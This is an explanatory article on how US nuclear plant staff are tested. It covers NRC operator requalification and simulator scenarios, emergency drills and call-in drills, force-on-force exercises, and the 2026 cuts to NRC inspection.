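# Testing whether nuclear plant staff can do their jobs: operator requalification, emergency drills and force-on-force exercises

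## What do these tests check that a staffing count cannot?

Operator requalification, emergency drills and force-on-force exercises are the main tests of the people who run and guard US nuclear power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, requires them in addition to its rules on how many people must be on shift. In requalification, the operators who work the reactor's controls take regular exams, partly in a replica of their control room. In an emergency drill, plant staff act out the response to an accident, from declaring the emergency to advising the authorities on how to protect the public. In a force-on-force exercise, the plant's guards defend it against a team playing the attackers.

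A staffing count is much easier to carry out than any of these tests. In 1983 the NRC wrote into its rules a minimum shift of two senior operators and two operators for a site with one running reactor, and an inspector can confirm that number with the roster and a look around the control room. This establishes that four licensed people were there, but not whether they would recognise an unusual accident at three in the morning.

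### Who does what in an emergency

eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (1987), the online text of the federal licensing rule as it stood in July 2026, defines an operator as a person licensed to manipulate a control of the plant. A senior operator may do the same and may also direct the other licensed operators. "Control" has a narrow meaning here: equipment whose manipulation directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which is the tendency of the chain reaction to speed up or die away. The staff who walk the buildings and turn valves by hand hold no NRC licence. A licence is good for one facility only, so an operator who moves to a different plant has to qualify again.

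The shift crew initially handles an emergency alone. A senior operator, usually the shift manager, decides whether conditions require the emergency plan, and an operating test under Part 55 may cover that decision. Other employees then come in from their offices or from home to form the emergency response organisation. They take over classifying the emergency, notifying state and local authorities, and advising whether people nearby should shelter or leave.

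Armed responders are the guards who must keep attackers away from the equipment that cools the fuel. They do not operate any of that equipment themselves.

### What the plant does without them

Nuclear plants divide work between people and machinery mostly by how fast it must be done. When power, pressure or coolant flow leaves its permitted range, the reactor protection system automatically sends the control rods into the core within seconds. This is called a reactor trip, and an operator can also start one by hand. A second set of circuits, the engineered safety features actuation system, starts the emergency cooling pumps and closes off pipes that lead out of the containment building.

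After a trip stops the chain reaction, radioactive decay in the fuel still produces heat, 6 or 7 percent of full power just after shutdown and around 1 percent a few hours later. The plant has to remove that heat for days, and the crew does most of its work during this period. It has to work out from the instruments what kind of accident it is facing. It may then have to find and isolate a leaking steam generator, bring the pressure down at a chosen rate, or line up a new source of water when a tank runs low, a step that some plants automate fully and others only in part. The crew also backs up the automatic systems by confirming, early in the emergency procedures, that the rods went in and the pumps started, and by doing the job by hand if they did not.

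The list of training events in Part 55 reflects this division. It includes losses of coolant and feedwater, but also control rods that will not move, the loss of a protection system channel, and the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects reactivity. The syllabus for the written examination also covers the safety systems' failure modes and "automatic and manual features".

IEEE Standard 603, the engineering standard for nuclear safety systems, makes it easier for operators to start a protective action than to stop one. It requires manual switches for starting protective actions, but once an action begins, it must run to completion, and only a deliberate act by an operator may return the equipment to normal. The NRC planned to add the standard's 2018 edition to its rules on 30 October 2026, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking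 Timeline* (2026). Draft NRC guidance from November 2026 would remove language that seemed to rule out digital replacements for both the protection and the actuation systems, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026).

### One operator, one valve

Many US reactors keep their cooling water from boiling by holding it under high pressure, which is regulated by a tank called the pressuriser. A relief valve on top of the tank opens by itself when the pressure climbs too high. If it then fails to close, coolant escapes. An operator can stop the loss by using a switch in the control room to shut the block valve, a second valve in the same pipe.

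There are four different things one might claim about this operator and this block valve, and people often run them together.

The least demanding requirement is presence, meaning that the operator is on shift, holds a valid licence and can reach the switch. The roster is enough to confirm this.

A staffing count does not show whether operators are competent. A competent operator would recognize from falling pressure and a hot discharge pipe that a relief valve was stuck open, even with many other alarms sounding, and would shut the block valve before the loss of coolant became serious. The NRC requires tests because the only way to observe this without waiting for a real event is to stage one.

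An operator can be competent at a task and never perform it on the job. In normal operation, automatic heaters and sprays hold the pressure steady, and nobody may touch the block valve for months except during routine checks. Use means that the operator does the task in day-to-day operation, and showing it requires the plant's logs rather than an examination result.

To keep a licence active under Part 55, a power-reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under a licensed colleague, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to duty. The shifts count only if the operator is "actively performing" the job, which means holding a crew position that requires a licence and carrying out its duties. An operator could meet that standard in a quarter when automatic systems made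 nearly every adjustment. The requirement keeps operators familiar with their plant, but it is weak evidence that they use their skills and comes closer to showing that they were present.

Human control of a critical action requires that the person's command prevails when it conflicts with the machine's, and that the person's own judgement decides the action. Suppose the block valve also takes commands from an automatic controller, and the operator turns the switch to "shut" while the controller signals "open". If the valve shuts, the operator's command has prevailed. Now suppose a screen recommends shutting the valve, and the operator shuts it. If the operator would have followed any recommendation on the screen, the operator's judgement did not decide the action, even though the operator turned the switch.

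The claim about control does not imply the others. A person can have full authority over a machine and no idea what to do with it. This was close to what happened at Three Mile Island, the accident that brought simulator testing into American law.

### How testing became law

On 28 March 1979 the relief valve at Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, stuck open. The reactor had already shut down automatically, and the emergency cooling pumps started automatically too. A light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, not that the valve had closed. The crew saw a high water level in the pressuriser, concluded that the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before anyone shut the block valve, and about half the core melted.

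The control room at Three Mile Island had its licensed crew, and the equipment responded to their commands, but they wrongly overrode the automatic cooling because they lacked the competence to recognise this particular accident. The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by John Kemeny, found that their training met NRC standards but was inadequate for the accident. It also found that their training simulator could not reproduce what they faced, a pressuriser filling up while the pressure fell. The operators had passed the tests of the day, and the plant's licence candidates had scored above the national average on NRC examinations, but those tests did not cover this situation.

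After the accident, Congress and the NRC's leadership put the safety of existing reactors ahead of licensing new ones, and the agency began to hold utilities to stricter operating standards. Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) recounts this history and adds that the reforms frustrated utilities, which felt that too many prescriptive standards were distracting them from the safety issues that mattered. That complaint has persisted and strongly influenced the 2026 rule changes.

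In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which became law in January 1983, Congress "authorized and directed" the NRC to issue, within twelve months, regulations or other guidance on the training and qualifications of plant staff (42 U.S.C. § 10226). These had to establish simulator training for new applicants and for requalification, operating tests on simulators, and requirements for how the NRC itself would administer requalification exams.

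The full revision of Part 55 came in March 1987, more than three years after that deadline, though the statute did let the agency use guidance in place of rules. Part of the difficulty was that the NRC had earlier held, according to a later Federal Register notice, that simulator experience was not necessarily equivalent to experience on a real plant. Industry and the public agreed, and few simulators of specific plants existed. The 1987 rule still required every operating test to include a walk through the plant and a session on an approved or certified simulation facility. It also required plants to test their simulators at intervals. Eventually every operating plant acquired a plant-referenced simulator, a working replica of its own control room driven by a computer model of that plant.

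The same rule still required candidates to make five significant changes to reactivity or power on the actual reactor before applying for a licence. In 2001 the NRC allowed them to make those changes on the simulator instead, citing better technology and 14 years of successful experience. The simulator is a fairly rigorous substitute because it has to model the plant's most recent load of fuel, and using it spares the plant some disruption. But a candidate can now meet the requirement without ever having changed the power of a real reactor.

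Three Mile Island also led the NRC to rewrite its emergency planning rules in 1980. Congress made mock attacks a legal requirement in 2005, after the September 2001 attacks changed what people thought a plant might have to withstand.

### The three kinds of test

Licensed operators must pass requalification to keep their licences. It is a continuing cycle of training and examination, no more than 24 months long, with a written examination and a yearly operating test, and it mainly tests the competence of individuals and control-room crews. The NRC is revising the rule. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) lists added flexibility in licensing control-room staff among the changes the agency proposed in September, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final version. A separate framework for advanced reactors, Part 53, is already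 final, as Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported in March. It adds a new kind of operator, the "generally licensed reactor operator". Under the eCFR text, the plant licensee's own training programme must include these operators' initial and requalification examinations, and the licensee must give an NRC representative the chance to attend the initial examination.

An emergency drill tests an organisation more than a person. Staff receive simulated information about worsening conditions at the plant and have to classify the emergency, make the notifications and recommend protective measures. A few drills are unannounced. A crew of excellent operators could still fail if the message to the county was late or wrong. In July the NRC proposed changes to emergency preparedness as part of a broader rule, and a final rule is expected in February 2027, according to Nuclear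 News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026).

In a force-on-force exercise, a mock adversary force with simulated weapons tries to reach equipment whose loss would probably damage the fuel, and the guards try to stop it. A count of armed responders is especially uninformative here, because the outcome depends on where they stand, how quickly they move and whether they can talk to one another. This test is also under the most pressure from the changes of 2026. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes revisions to NRC inspection, including the force-on-force programme, that cut security inspection resources by about 50 percent and safety inspection resources by about 38 percent. In June the NRC (2026) also proposed replacing many prescriptive security requirements with performance-based ones, which set the result a plant must achieve and give the licensee more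 choice in how to achieve it. Under such rules, the NRC would rely more on tests of the guard force to show that a plant is protected, while having about half the previous security inspection resources.

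## How are licensed operators re-tested on the simulator?

Under the requalification rule (10 CFR 55.59), as FindLaw reproduces it, the plant licensee must promptly start a new programme each time one finishes, for as long as the operator holds a licence.

The plant licensee sets, runs and grades both the written examination and the yearly operating test, then certifies to the NRC that the operator passed. The NRC inspects how well the licensee did this. The licensee is therefore judging its own staff, and it has an interest in passing them because it needs enough licensed operators to fill its shifts.

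Most of the detail is in Inspection Procedure 71111.11, the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), which took effect in January 2025. It gives inspectors instructions and checklists to compare with the plant's tests and its NRC-approved training programme. The NRC reissued the procedure on 1 May 2026, according to its running list, *Inspection Procedures*, but the numbers below for the make-up of the tests and the failure thresholds come from the January 2025 version.

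### The two-year cycle

Plants usually divide the 24 months into training cycles. Within a cycle, the same classes and simulator sessions repeat each week so that crews can take turns coming off shift to attend. A cycle near the midpoint of the programme typically includes an operating test, and one near the end includes an operating test and the written examination.

The NRC interprets "annual" as at least once every calendar year, so an operator could take the test in January of one year and December of the next, about 23 months apart, and still comply. On the typical schedule, the gap is closer to a year.

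Part 55 lists 27 events that training must cover where they apply to the plant's design. Twelve are required every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. The other 15, such as a break in a main steam line, are required every two years. Operators may use the simulator for any event they do not carry out on the plant itself, which in practice means all of the accidents.

A licensee can replace this fixed list with its own programme if the NRC approves it. The programme must follow a "systems approach to training", in which the licensee analyses the job, sets learning objectives, teaches to them, tests whether trainees have met them, and revises the training based on how people perform at work. NRC's *Oversight Program* describes the agency's inspection, generally every other year, as a check on the testing and revision steps.

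The written examination samples the subjects of the original licence examination, and inspectors expect at least 30 questions. Operators may consult plant documents for some questions, but a question is flawed if they only have to find the right page. A question is also flawed if its wording gives the answer away or if at least two of the wrong answers are implausible. Inspectors rate difficulty from 1 to 5 and count a rating of 1 or 5 as a flaw. An examination meets the standard if no more than 20 percent of its questions are flawed, which allows six in an examination of 30.

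### What the operating test contains

The operating test has an individual part and a crew part. In the individual part, each operator does at least five job performance measures, which are single tasks in which an evaluator checks every critical step. Two take place in the simulator or control room and two out in the plant. The fifth can be of any kind, including an administrative task. The plant is usually running during the test, so an operator who has to shut a valve there walks to it and, without touching it, explains what to do. The evaluator then tells the operator the result.

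At least 40 percent of these tasks must be "alternate path", meaning the normal method fails partway through. For example, an operator might be told to start a cooling pump and find that its discharge valve will not open. The operator must then recognise the problem and find another way to supply the cooling. Without such tasks, an operator could pass this part of the test mainly by following written steps in order.

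NRC guidance also sets limits on difficulty. A task is probably too easy if it has only one step or requires only recall from memory, and probably too hard if it has more than 30 steps or takes more than 45 minutes.

In the crew part, each operator completes at least two simulator scenarios as part of a team. Training staff in a booth next to the simulator insert the faults and play everyone outside the control room, such as a worker the crew sends to check a pump. Each scenario must include a minimum number of events of several kinds, and an event counts only if it requires an action that an evaluator can verify against a written standard. If a scenario has three malfunctions when the minimum is five, the inspector records two flaws.

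### One scenario, from first alarm to grading

The following scenario is invented, but it would meet every minimum at a pressurised water reactor, the type at Three Mile Island.

The simulator starts at full power with nothing wrong. After a few minutes, an alarm sounds for high pressure in the pressuriser. The pressure is normal, but one of the instruments measuring it has failed and reads too high. The automatic controller relies on that instrument, so it opens the sprays, and the real pressure starts to fall. The operator at the panel has to notice that the other instruments read lower, switch the controller to manual and close the sprays.

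Meanwhile the supervisor, a senior operator, opens the procedure for a failed instrument and then the technical specifications, the part of the licence that limits how long the plant may run with equipment out of service. The instrument also feeds the reactor protection system, so the supervisor has to work out what the crew must do about the failed channel, and by when.

Once the plant is steady again, the booth operator stops the charging pump, which replaces coolant as it leaves the system. The crew goes to a second procedure and starts the spare pump.

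Then a tube bursts in one of the steam generators. In these large heat exchangers, radioactive reactor coolant flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water into steam for the turbine. The coolant is at a much higher pressure than the water around the tubes, so it pours through the break and can then escape into the open air through the relief valves on the steam lines. The pressuriser level drops faster than the charging pump can restore it.

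The crew trips the reactor, enters the emergency procedures and starts emergency injection. One injection pump fails as it starts, and the other does not respond to its automatic start signal. For the first critical task, an operator must notice that no water is flowing and start the second pump by hand. The second critical task is to identify the steam generator with the burst tube and shut off its steam and feedwater lines. The scenario guide sets in advance the time or plant condition by which the crew must complete each task. The crew then moves to the procedure for a burst tube and begins cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure. The scenario ends when the lead evaluator stops the simulator.

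| Kind of event | Minimum | In this scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions in total | 5 | Pressure instrument, charging pump, burst tube, two injection pumps |
| Malfunctions after the crew enters the emergency procedures | 1 | The injection pumps |
| Abnormal conditions | 2 | Pressure instrument, charging pump |
| Major transients | 1 | Burst tube |
| Emergency procedures beyond the one for a reactor trip | 1 | Procedure for a burst tube |
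| Critical tasks | 2 | Start the injection pump by hand, isolate the steam generator |
| Uses of the technical specifications | 1 | Failed pressure instrument |

The evaluators then compare notes and decide on grades. Besides the critical tasks, they consider how the crew communicated, which alarms it dealt with first, whether it used the procedures correctly, and how well the supervisor directed the work.

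They grade the crew and its members separately. Suppose the operator responsible for the injection pumps did not notice that neither pump was running, but the supervisor caught this during a routine check and ordered the second pump started in time. The crew could pass because it completed its critical task, but the operator could still fail. If nobody had started the pump in time, the crew would normally fail.

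Grading the crew as a whole makes sense because real crews are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. But a strong supervisor can compensate for a weak operator through two scenarios, and that operator may be working under someone else in a real tube rupture. The individual grades, and the job performance measures that each operator does alone, partly address this.

NRC inspectors who observe a test watch the evaluators as well as the operators. They check whether an evaluator gave someone a hint, whether the booth staff set up the simulator correctly, and whether they themselves agree with every pass and fail. If the plant's evaluators missed an error and passed an operator who should have failed, that counts against the plant. The inspectors are not allowed to suggest changes to the test items and should not interfere with the examination.

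### What happens after a failure

When an operator or crew fails, the plant normally takes them off shift duty, retrains them and examines them again. Under Part 55, the NRC may also require extra training, and evidence that the operator has completed it, before the operator returns to licensed work.

The second examination must match the part that the operator failed. A written retest must have at least 30 questions. A retest on job performance measures must include at least five more, with the same share of alternate paths. A scenario retest must include at least two more scenarios, each with the full set of events. An operator who failed individually during a crew scenario may sometimes take an easier retest consisting of one or more job performance measures.

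The plant may not reuse any item from the first examination unchanged. Every event in a reused scenario must differ enough to require a different course of action. In the example above, moving the burst tube to another steam generator would probably not be enough, because the crew would respond in almost the same way.

The NRC also calculates two failure rates for the plant as a whole, one for individuals, counting anyone who failed any part, and one for crews. If either exceeds 20 percent, the NRC treats this as a performance deficiency, meaning that the plant fell short of a standard it should have met, though typically without violating a regulation. A failure still counts toward these rates if the individual or crew passes the second examination.

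A plant with five crews exceeds the 20 percent threshold only if at least two crews fail, since one failure is exactly 20 percent. A plant with four crews exceeds it if one crew fails. Among 50 individual operators, 11 failures are needed to exceed it.

With so few crews, a plant with a poor programme can easily stay within the 20 percent limit. If each of five crews independently had a 30 percent chance of failing, the plant would have at most one failure, and so stay within the limit, in about 53 percent of its annual tests. If each crew had only a 5 percent chance of failing, the plant would exceed the limit in about 2 percent of tests. A crew failure rate above 20 percent is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but a rate within the limit is only weak evidence that the crews are competent.

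If at least 50 percent of crews fail (three of five), this can trigger a wider inspection of training under a separate procedure, IP 41500. So can serious operator errors in the real plant with poor training as a root cause, signs that the systems approach to training has broken down, and allegations about the programme. The inspection is not automatic, because the regional office must first consult the NRC's operator licensing staff and get its regional administrator's agreement. When the concern is less serious, an inspector who sees a crew fail in the simulator can ask for the NRC to watch more crews.

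### When the NRC gives the examination itself

Part 55 lets the NRC administer the written examination and operating test itself instead of accepting the licensee's certificate. According to NRC guidance, it should do this when it has lost confidence in the licensee's ability to examine its own operators. One trigger is a pair of "white" findings, one for the quality of the written examination and one for that of the operating test. White is the second-lowest of the NRC's four colour grades for safety significance, above green. Another trigger is an actual compromise of an examination, and allegations can also be enough.

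A high failure rate is not on this list. A plant where half the operators fail a sound examination has a training problem, but its testing works, so it can keep testing them. The NRC has more reason to step in when nearly everyone passes an examination that is too easy. This is reasonable, but it depends on inspectors looking at enough of the plant's test material to tell whether crews passed because they were competent or because the examination was easy.

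The 1987 version of Part 55 required every operator to pass a requalification examination given by the NRC at least once during the six-year term of a licence. The agency removed this requirement in February 1994 and moved its examiners to inspecting the plants' requalification programmes. It argued that poor operator performance was generally caused by a weak programme at the plant, so inspecting programmes was a better use of examiners than testing operators one at a time. By the agency's figures at the time, the share of individuals passing had also risen, from a little over 80 percent when this round of NRC examinations began in the late 1980s to about 90 percent in 1991.

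Current results are difficult to compare with those. The NRC collects them plant by plant, and each plant now writes and marks its own examination, so a higher pass rate could come from better operators or from easier tests. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a staff paper from February, reports that inspection and operating data have not revealed performance issues in operator requalification. This indirectly suggests that few plants exceed the 20 percent threshold, but the typical pass rate could still be 85 percent or 99 percent.

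### How closely the simulator must match the plant

All of this depends on the simulator behaving like the plant. The fidelity rule, 10 CFR 55.46, requires a plant-referenced simulator to "demonstrate expected plant response" to what operators do and to normal, transient and accident conditions (text from FindLaw). The requirement covers only the conditions that the simulator was designed to reproduce, but the simulator must be able to run every one of the 27 listed training events that applies to the plant. The list includes large and small coolant leaks and saturated coolant, which is coolant that has reached its boiling point, so it covers the kind of accident that the Three Mile Island crew's simulator could not reproduce.

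The licensee must test the simulator throughout its life and correct any discrepancies in the model or the hardware, including those found when instructors try out a new scenario. It must keep the results of each test for four years, or until newer results replace them. When an operating test or inspection is due, it must show the NRC any failures it has not yet corrected. The rule sets no deadline for the corrections.

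Inspectors review the plant's lists of open and closed simulator faults and check whether the licensee compared the simulator with the right data. For a reactor trip or a change in power, the licensee can use recordings from the real plant. No plant has recordings of most serious accidents, so for those the licensee uses "best-estimate" data from more detailed computer models. The simulator can match those models and still differ from a real accident in ways the testing would not reveal.

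### Fewer inspections from 2026

Under the January 2025 procedure, the NRC planned about 82 hours of operator inspection a year at a typical site. Sixteen hours were for watching operators in the real control room on four occasions, 16 for watching four training sessions or tests, and two for collecting examination results. The biennial review took the most time, at 96 hours every second year. A team of at least two spent a week on site watching an operating test and also reviewed at least ten job performance measures, four scenarios and one complete written examination.

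On 25 March 2026 the five-member Commission that heads the agency approved a smaller programme in a memorandum, NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). The separate control-room observations end, and the number of training and test observations falls by half. Two people still carry out the biennial review, but they watch less of the operating test, read less of the examination material, and check fewer simulator tests and medical records. The staff paper had proposed cutting all reactor safety inspection, including operator inspection, from 1,145 planned hours a year to 797. The staff had wanted a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, but the Commission reduced it to once every three years. The staff paper proposed no change to the make-up of the operating test or to the 20 percent threshold. The new manual chapter for the overall programme, NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program*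 (2026), took effect on 1 July.

The NRC was responding to the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law that required it to find ways to improve its oversight, and to a May 2025 executive order to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants. NRC staff also argued that the industry's record justified less inspection. The annual number of accident precursors, which are events or equipment failures that bring a plant measurably closer to core damage, had fallen by about 60 percent over 25 years. Reactor trips since 2020 had occurred at about half the rate of the early 2000s, despite a slight recent increase.

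These improvements are real, but they show little about how well operators perform. The paper credits plant modifications, better maintenance, extra equipment and fewer components whose failure alone could cause a trip, and its examples don't include operator training. A plant that trips less often is safer, but its crews also handle fewer real events, which if anything makes the simulator tests more important.

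The staff concluded that control-room observations did not need separate hours because the NRC's resident inspectors, who work at each plant full time, already see operators at work during other inspections. Inspectors will still be in the control room, but the old requirement made them choose periods of heightened activity or risk, such as a startup, and watch the crew with a checklist. An inspector who is there to look at a pump test may not pay the same attention to how the supervisor runs the shift. The required observations were also one of the few parts of the procedure that covered operators' real work rather than their training and tests.

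The NRC narrowed the biennial review because it had not been finding problems. That may be because the plants' programmes are good. But they may stay good partly because the NRC checks them, in which case any decline would not appear in the record until some time after the checks were cut.

The review team may also have less expertise than before. Previously, both members were preferably qualified examiners, although only one had to be. Now the second member may be a resident inspector, who can do the work that needs no substantial extra training. Under the 2025 procedure, resident inspectors were not expected to review test quality or examination security in depth, because they had limited observation time and varying experience with operator licensing. If the team has only one examiner, that person may have to do most of this in-depth review alone.

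NRC staff warned that scaling back operator requalification and other inspections "could be interpreted as deprioritizing important safety areas" and could delay the discovery of early signs that safety is getting worse. The formal dissent that the paper records was about another change, which raises the threshold for documenting an inspection finding. A finding will now generally need some actual impact on the plant or on its ability to respond to an emergency. It is not obvious how a crew's failure in a simulator fits that standard. On 30 April the NRC reissued its separate process for grading requalification findings, according to the agency's manual contents list (NRC (2026)).

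Under the Commission's conditions, resident inspectors are to get any training they need for the work they take over from regional specialists. The staff will review the new programme's effectiveness by December 2028, and must assess the combined effect of this and the other regulatory changes within 24 months of the final rules that follow from the executive order. If safety performance declines significantly, the NRC can adjust the inspections again. This safeguard is slow for operator testing, because a crew's skills could decline for years before an event at the plant required them.

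The requalification rule has not changed yet. In February, NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) gave 22 April as the estimated date for a proposal to revise Part 55. The agency's large July licensing proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, does not list Part 55 in its heading among the parts it would amend, and none of the 17 key provisions summarised in Nuclear News's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) concerns requalification. The existing cycle of tests stays in force until the NRC finalises the changes to control-room licensing that it proposed in September.

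## How do emergency drills work, and how many are a surprise?

The burst-tube accident described above would also force the crew to start the plant's emergency plan. The outcome would then depend partly on people outside the control room, many of whom work in offices and spend most of the year on other work.

### The first hour

US plants sort emergencies into four classes: unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. Each plant keeps a list of "emergency action levels", the readings and conditions that determine the class. Under the NRC's detailed emergency planning rules, in Appendix E to Part 50, the shift must declare an emergency within 15 minutes of its instruments showing that the plant has passed one of these levels. The plant must then notify state and local authorities within another 15 minutes, and the NRC immediately after that, no later than an hour after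 the declaration.

Suppose the tube bursts at 10:00 and the crew needs emergency injection at 10:04. At a typical plant of this type, this is an alert because the reactor coolant system has failed. That system is one of three barriers between the fuel's radioactivity and the public. The shift manager has until 10:19 to declare the alert. If the manager declares it at 10:12, the notification is due by 10:27.

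At 10:40 a relief valve on the damaged steam generator sticks open, which gives the coolant a path into the open air. Two barriers have now failed, so the emergency becomes a site area emergency and both clocks start again. If the fuel then overheats and its metal cladding fails, it becomes a general emergency, and plant staff must also recommend which areas should evacuate or shelter, usually based on the wind direction. State or local officials make the decision, but they may have little other information in the first half hour. If the staff misread the wind direction, officials could evacuate the wrong towns even though the accident was classified correctly.

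Until the emergency response organisation arrives, the shift does all of this while trying to control the accident. Once the organisation arrives, its engineers advise the control room from the technical support centre, and repair teams work from the operations support centre. Staff at the emergency operations facility, often some miles away, estimate radiation doses and deal with the authorities. Others handle the press from a joint information centre.

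### How controllers run a drill

A small group at the plant writes the scenario and keeps it secret from the participants. The scenario includes a timeline of failures, the data each centre should receive, and the emergency class participants should declare at each point. The control room crew normally takes part from the simulator so the plant can keep running.

The simulator can't supply all the information players need, so controllers go with them and provide the rest. A monitoring team drives to a road downwind, switches on its instrument and holds it as the procedure requires before the controller tells them the reading. A mechanic sent to repair a pump collects the right tools and permits, then describes the repair without doing it, as operators do in their job performance measures. Phone calls to the county are real, but the caller says that this is a drill.

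Controllers also keep the simulated accident on schedule. If the engineers find a way to restore cooling in the first hour, a controller may have to tell them that it didn't work, because the county's evacuation staff still need to practise their part. A large exercise is therefore a poor test of whether the organisation could stop an accident, but a better test of whether people notice what is happening and tell each other.

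Appendix E requires the players and evaluators to hold a critique after every exercise or drill, and the plant must correct any weaknesses they find. Under NRC's *Attachment 82002.04*, a procedure for inspecting exercises, inspectors watch the staff in the control room and other centres and look for weaknesses that may mean the plant fails a planning standard. They also tell the plant about problems that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which evaluates state and local responders, has proposed to record as deficiencies. In its routine oversight, the NRC puts a lot of weight on whether the plant's critique catches the errors NRC inspectors saw, and missing an error in the critique can count against the plant more than the error itself.

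### One exercise every two years

Section 50.47 of the NRC's rules requires plants to hold periodic exercises and drills and to correct any deficiencies they reveal. Appendix E sets the schedule. Each plant holds an evaluated exercise every two years, normally with state and local authorities, and sends the NRC the scenario at least 60 days beforehand. Between these exercises, it must hold at least one drill that combines several of the main emergency functions, such as classifying the event and organising repairs. Instructors may coach during these drills, and participants can try solutions without a controller overruling them. Plants also run narrower drills, for instance on treating a contaminated casualty.

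In 1996 the onsite exercise went from yearly to every two years. NRC (1996) summarised the petition that led to the change, in which the petitioner called the yearly exercise "resource intensive but of marginal importance to safety". One objection was that a two-year gap would make state liaison staff and their counterparts at the plant less proficient. The NRC replied that it didn't intend this, and that plants would have to let state and local governments join their drills on request. That deals with the objection only where a state asks, and a state with a small budget and no recent accident has little reason to ask.

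A more serious problem was that participants could predict the scenario. An exercise had to give the county something to do, so year after year the accident got steadily worse until it released radioactivity, and anyone who had taken part twice knew to expect a general emergency. The exercises also left out attacks on the plant. In 2008 the NRC endorsed industry guidance for attack-based drills, but *NRC Revises Stance on Emergency Drills* (Environmental Protection, 2008) described these as voluntary "no fault" drills that neither the NRC nor FEMA evaluated.

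The NRC changed both in a 2011 revision of Appendix E. Scenarios must now give reasonable assurance that players aren't responding to what they expect to happen. Within each eight-year cycle, a plant's exercises must include:

- hostile action against the site
- an accident with no release, or one too small to call for protecting the public
- an emergency that begins as a site area or general emergency, or escalates to one rapidly
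- the use of emergency measures for the loss of a large part of the plant to fire or explosion
- outside help, such as fire crews, working with the plant's own staff

A cycle has only four evaluated exercises, so some must combine elements. The no-release scenario probably does the most to stop participants guessing what will happen, since they can no longer be sure that the exercise will reach the most severe emergency class.

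### Which drills must be a surprise

None of these rules requires a plant to hold an unannounced emergency exercise or call-in drill. Section 50.47 and Appendix E control what participants know about the scenario, but not whether they know the date.

Appendix R to Part 50, the fire protection rule for plants licensed before 1979, explicitly requires at least one unannounced drill a year for each shift's fire brigade. The brigade must not know that a drill is planned until it begins. Each shift must also have at least one drill a year on a back shift, outside normal daytime hours, and every three years outsiders critique an unannounced drill chosen at random. Some older plants have since moved to a different fire standard. Appendix R shows that the NRC can require surprise drills when it wants to. A fire brigade is also much easier to surprise, because its members are already on site and no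 county has to take part.

The NRC and FEMA review emergency plans against their joint guidance, NUREG-0654. The 1980 version called for the wider organisation's exercises to include one starting between 6 p.m. and midnight and another between midnight and 6 a.m., with some exercises unannounced. FEMA guidance from 2002 still directed reviewers of state and local plans to the 1980 criteria.

Requiring a full exercise to be a surprise was always awkward. Several governments, federal evaluators, hospitals and many volunteers have to agree on a date months ahead, so a few hundred people know when it will happen. It also makes little sense to wake a volunteer ambulance crew when the main purpose is to check whether the plant's engineers can be reached by phone.

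The second revision of NUREG-0654, from 2019, is organised around the eight-year cycle. Over that cycle, a typical plant holds four evaluated exercises on known dates and at least four combined drills, which are usually scheduled in advance too. Generally, the only surprise now comes from some of the separate call-in drills held outside working hours. These test whether staff report to their posts but don't simulate an accident. How often they happen, and whether anyone actually has to travel, depends on the plant's emergency plan.

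A licensee must still keep the commitments in its emergency plan. It needs the NRC's approval before dropping a surprise drill from the plan if doing so would make the plan less effective. This protection may not last, for reasons given below.

### A call-in drill, step by step

The standard behind these drills requires enough staff on shift at all times and "timely augmentation" of that staff, as the NRC quotes it, but sets no time limit in minutes. The 1980 guidance set times of 30 and 60 minutes for different positions. The 2019 version allows 60 and 90 minutes, counted from the declaration of an alert or higher emergency class. The longer times are more realistic for people who live far from the plant, but the shift has to work longer without help. Individual plants may have other times in their approved plans.

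Imagine a drill on a Sunday in January. Only an emergency planner, the shift manager and a few evaluators know about it.

At 9:40 p.m. the shift manager declares a simulated alert, and timing starts. Someone on shift has to activate the automatic calling system, so if this takes ten minutes, a sixth of the first hour has gone before any phone rings. The system then contacts everyone in the emergency response organisation. Each person who answers reports whether they are fit for duty, which excludes anyone who has been drinking, and how long they need to get there. The system keeps calling until someone has been found for each position.

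People then drive in, pass through security, collect their radiation badges and sign in on a board at their centre. The centre's manager can declare it ready only when the minimum positions are filled, so eleven engineers without a radiation specialist aren't enough. At 10:40 the evaluators record which 60-minute positions are empty, and at 11:10 they do the same for the 90-minute positions. They usually send everyone home after a short equipment check.

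In a simpler version, nobody drives in. The planner uses each person's estimated travel time to work out when the centres would have been ready. This reveals wrong phone numbers and rosters with too few people, but not icy roads or badges that have stopped working. Eskom, South Africa's state utility, uses both kinds of drill. Its *Emergency Exercise Management and Assessment* (2024) describes a phone test in which staff must call back within 15 minutes and everyone must be reachable within 35. In its "touch-the-wall" drill, held outside normal working hours, standby staff must drive to their emergency centre within the response time for their position.

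Even if most people respond when called, a plant may not fill every emergency position. Suppose it must fill 30 positions and has four qualified people for each, every one of whom has a 70 percent chance of arriving on time. The chance that a given position stays empty is less than 1 percent, but the chance that at least one of the 30 does is about 22 percent. This assumes that people's absences are unrelated, which is optimistic on the night of a snowstorm or a big football game. Plants reduce the risk by keeping one team formally on call, and an unannounced drill is the most direct way to find out whether that team stays sober and near the plant.

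### What the NRC counts

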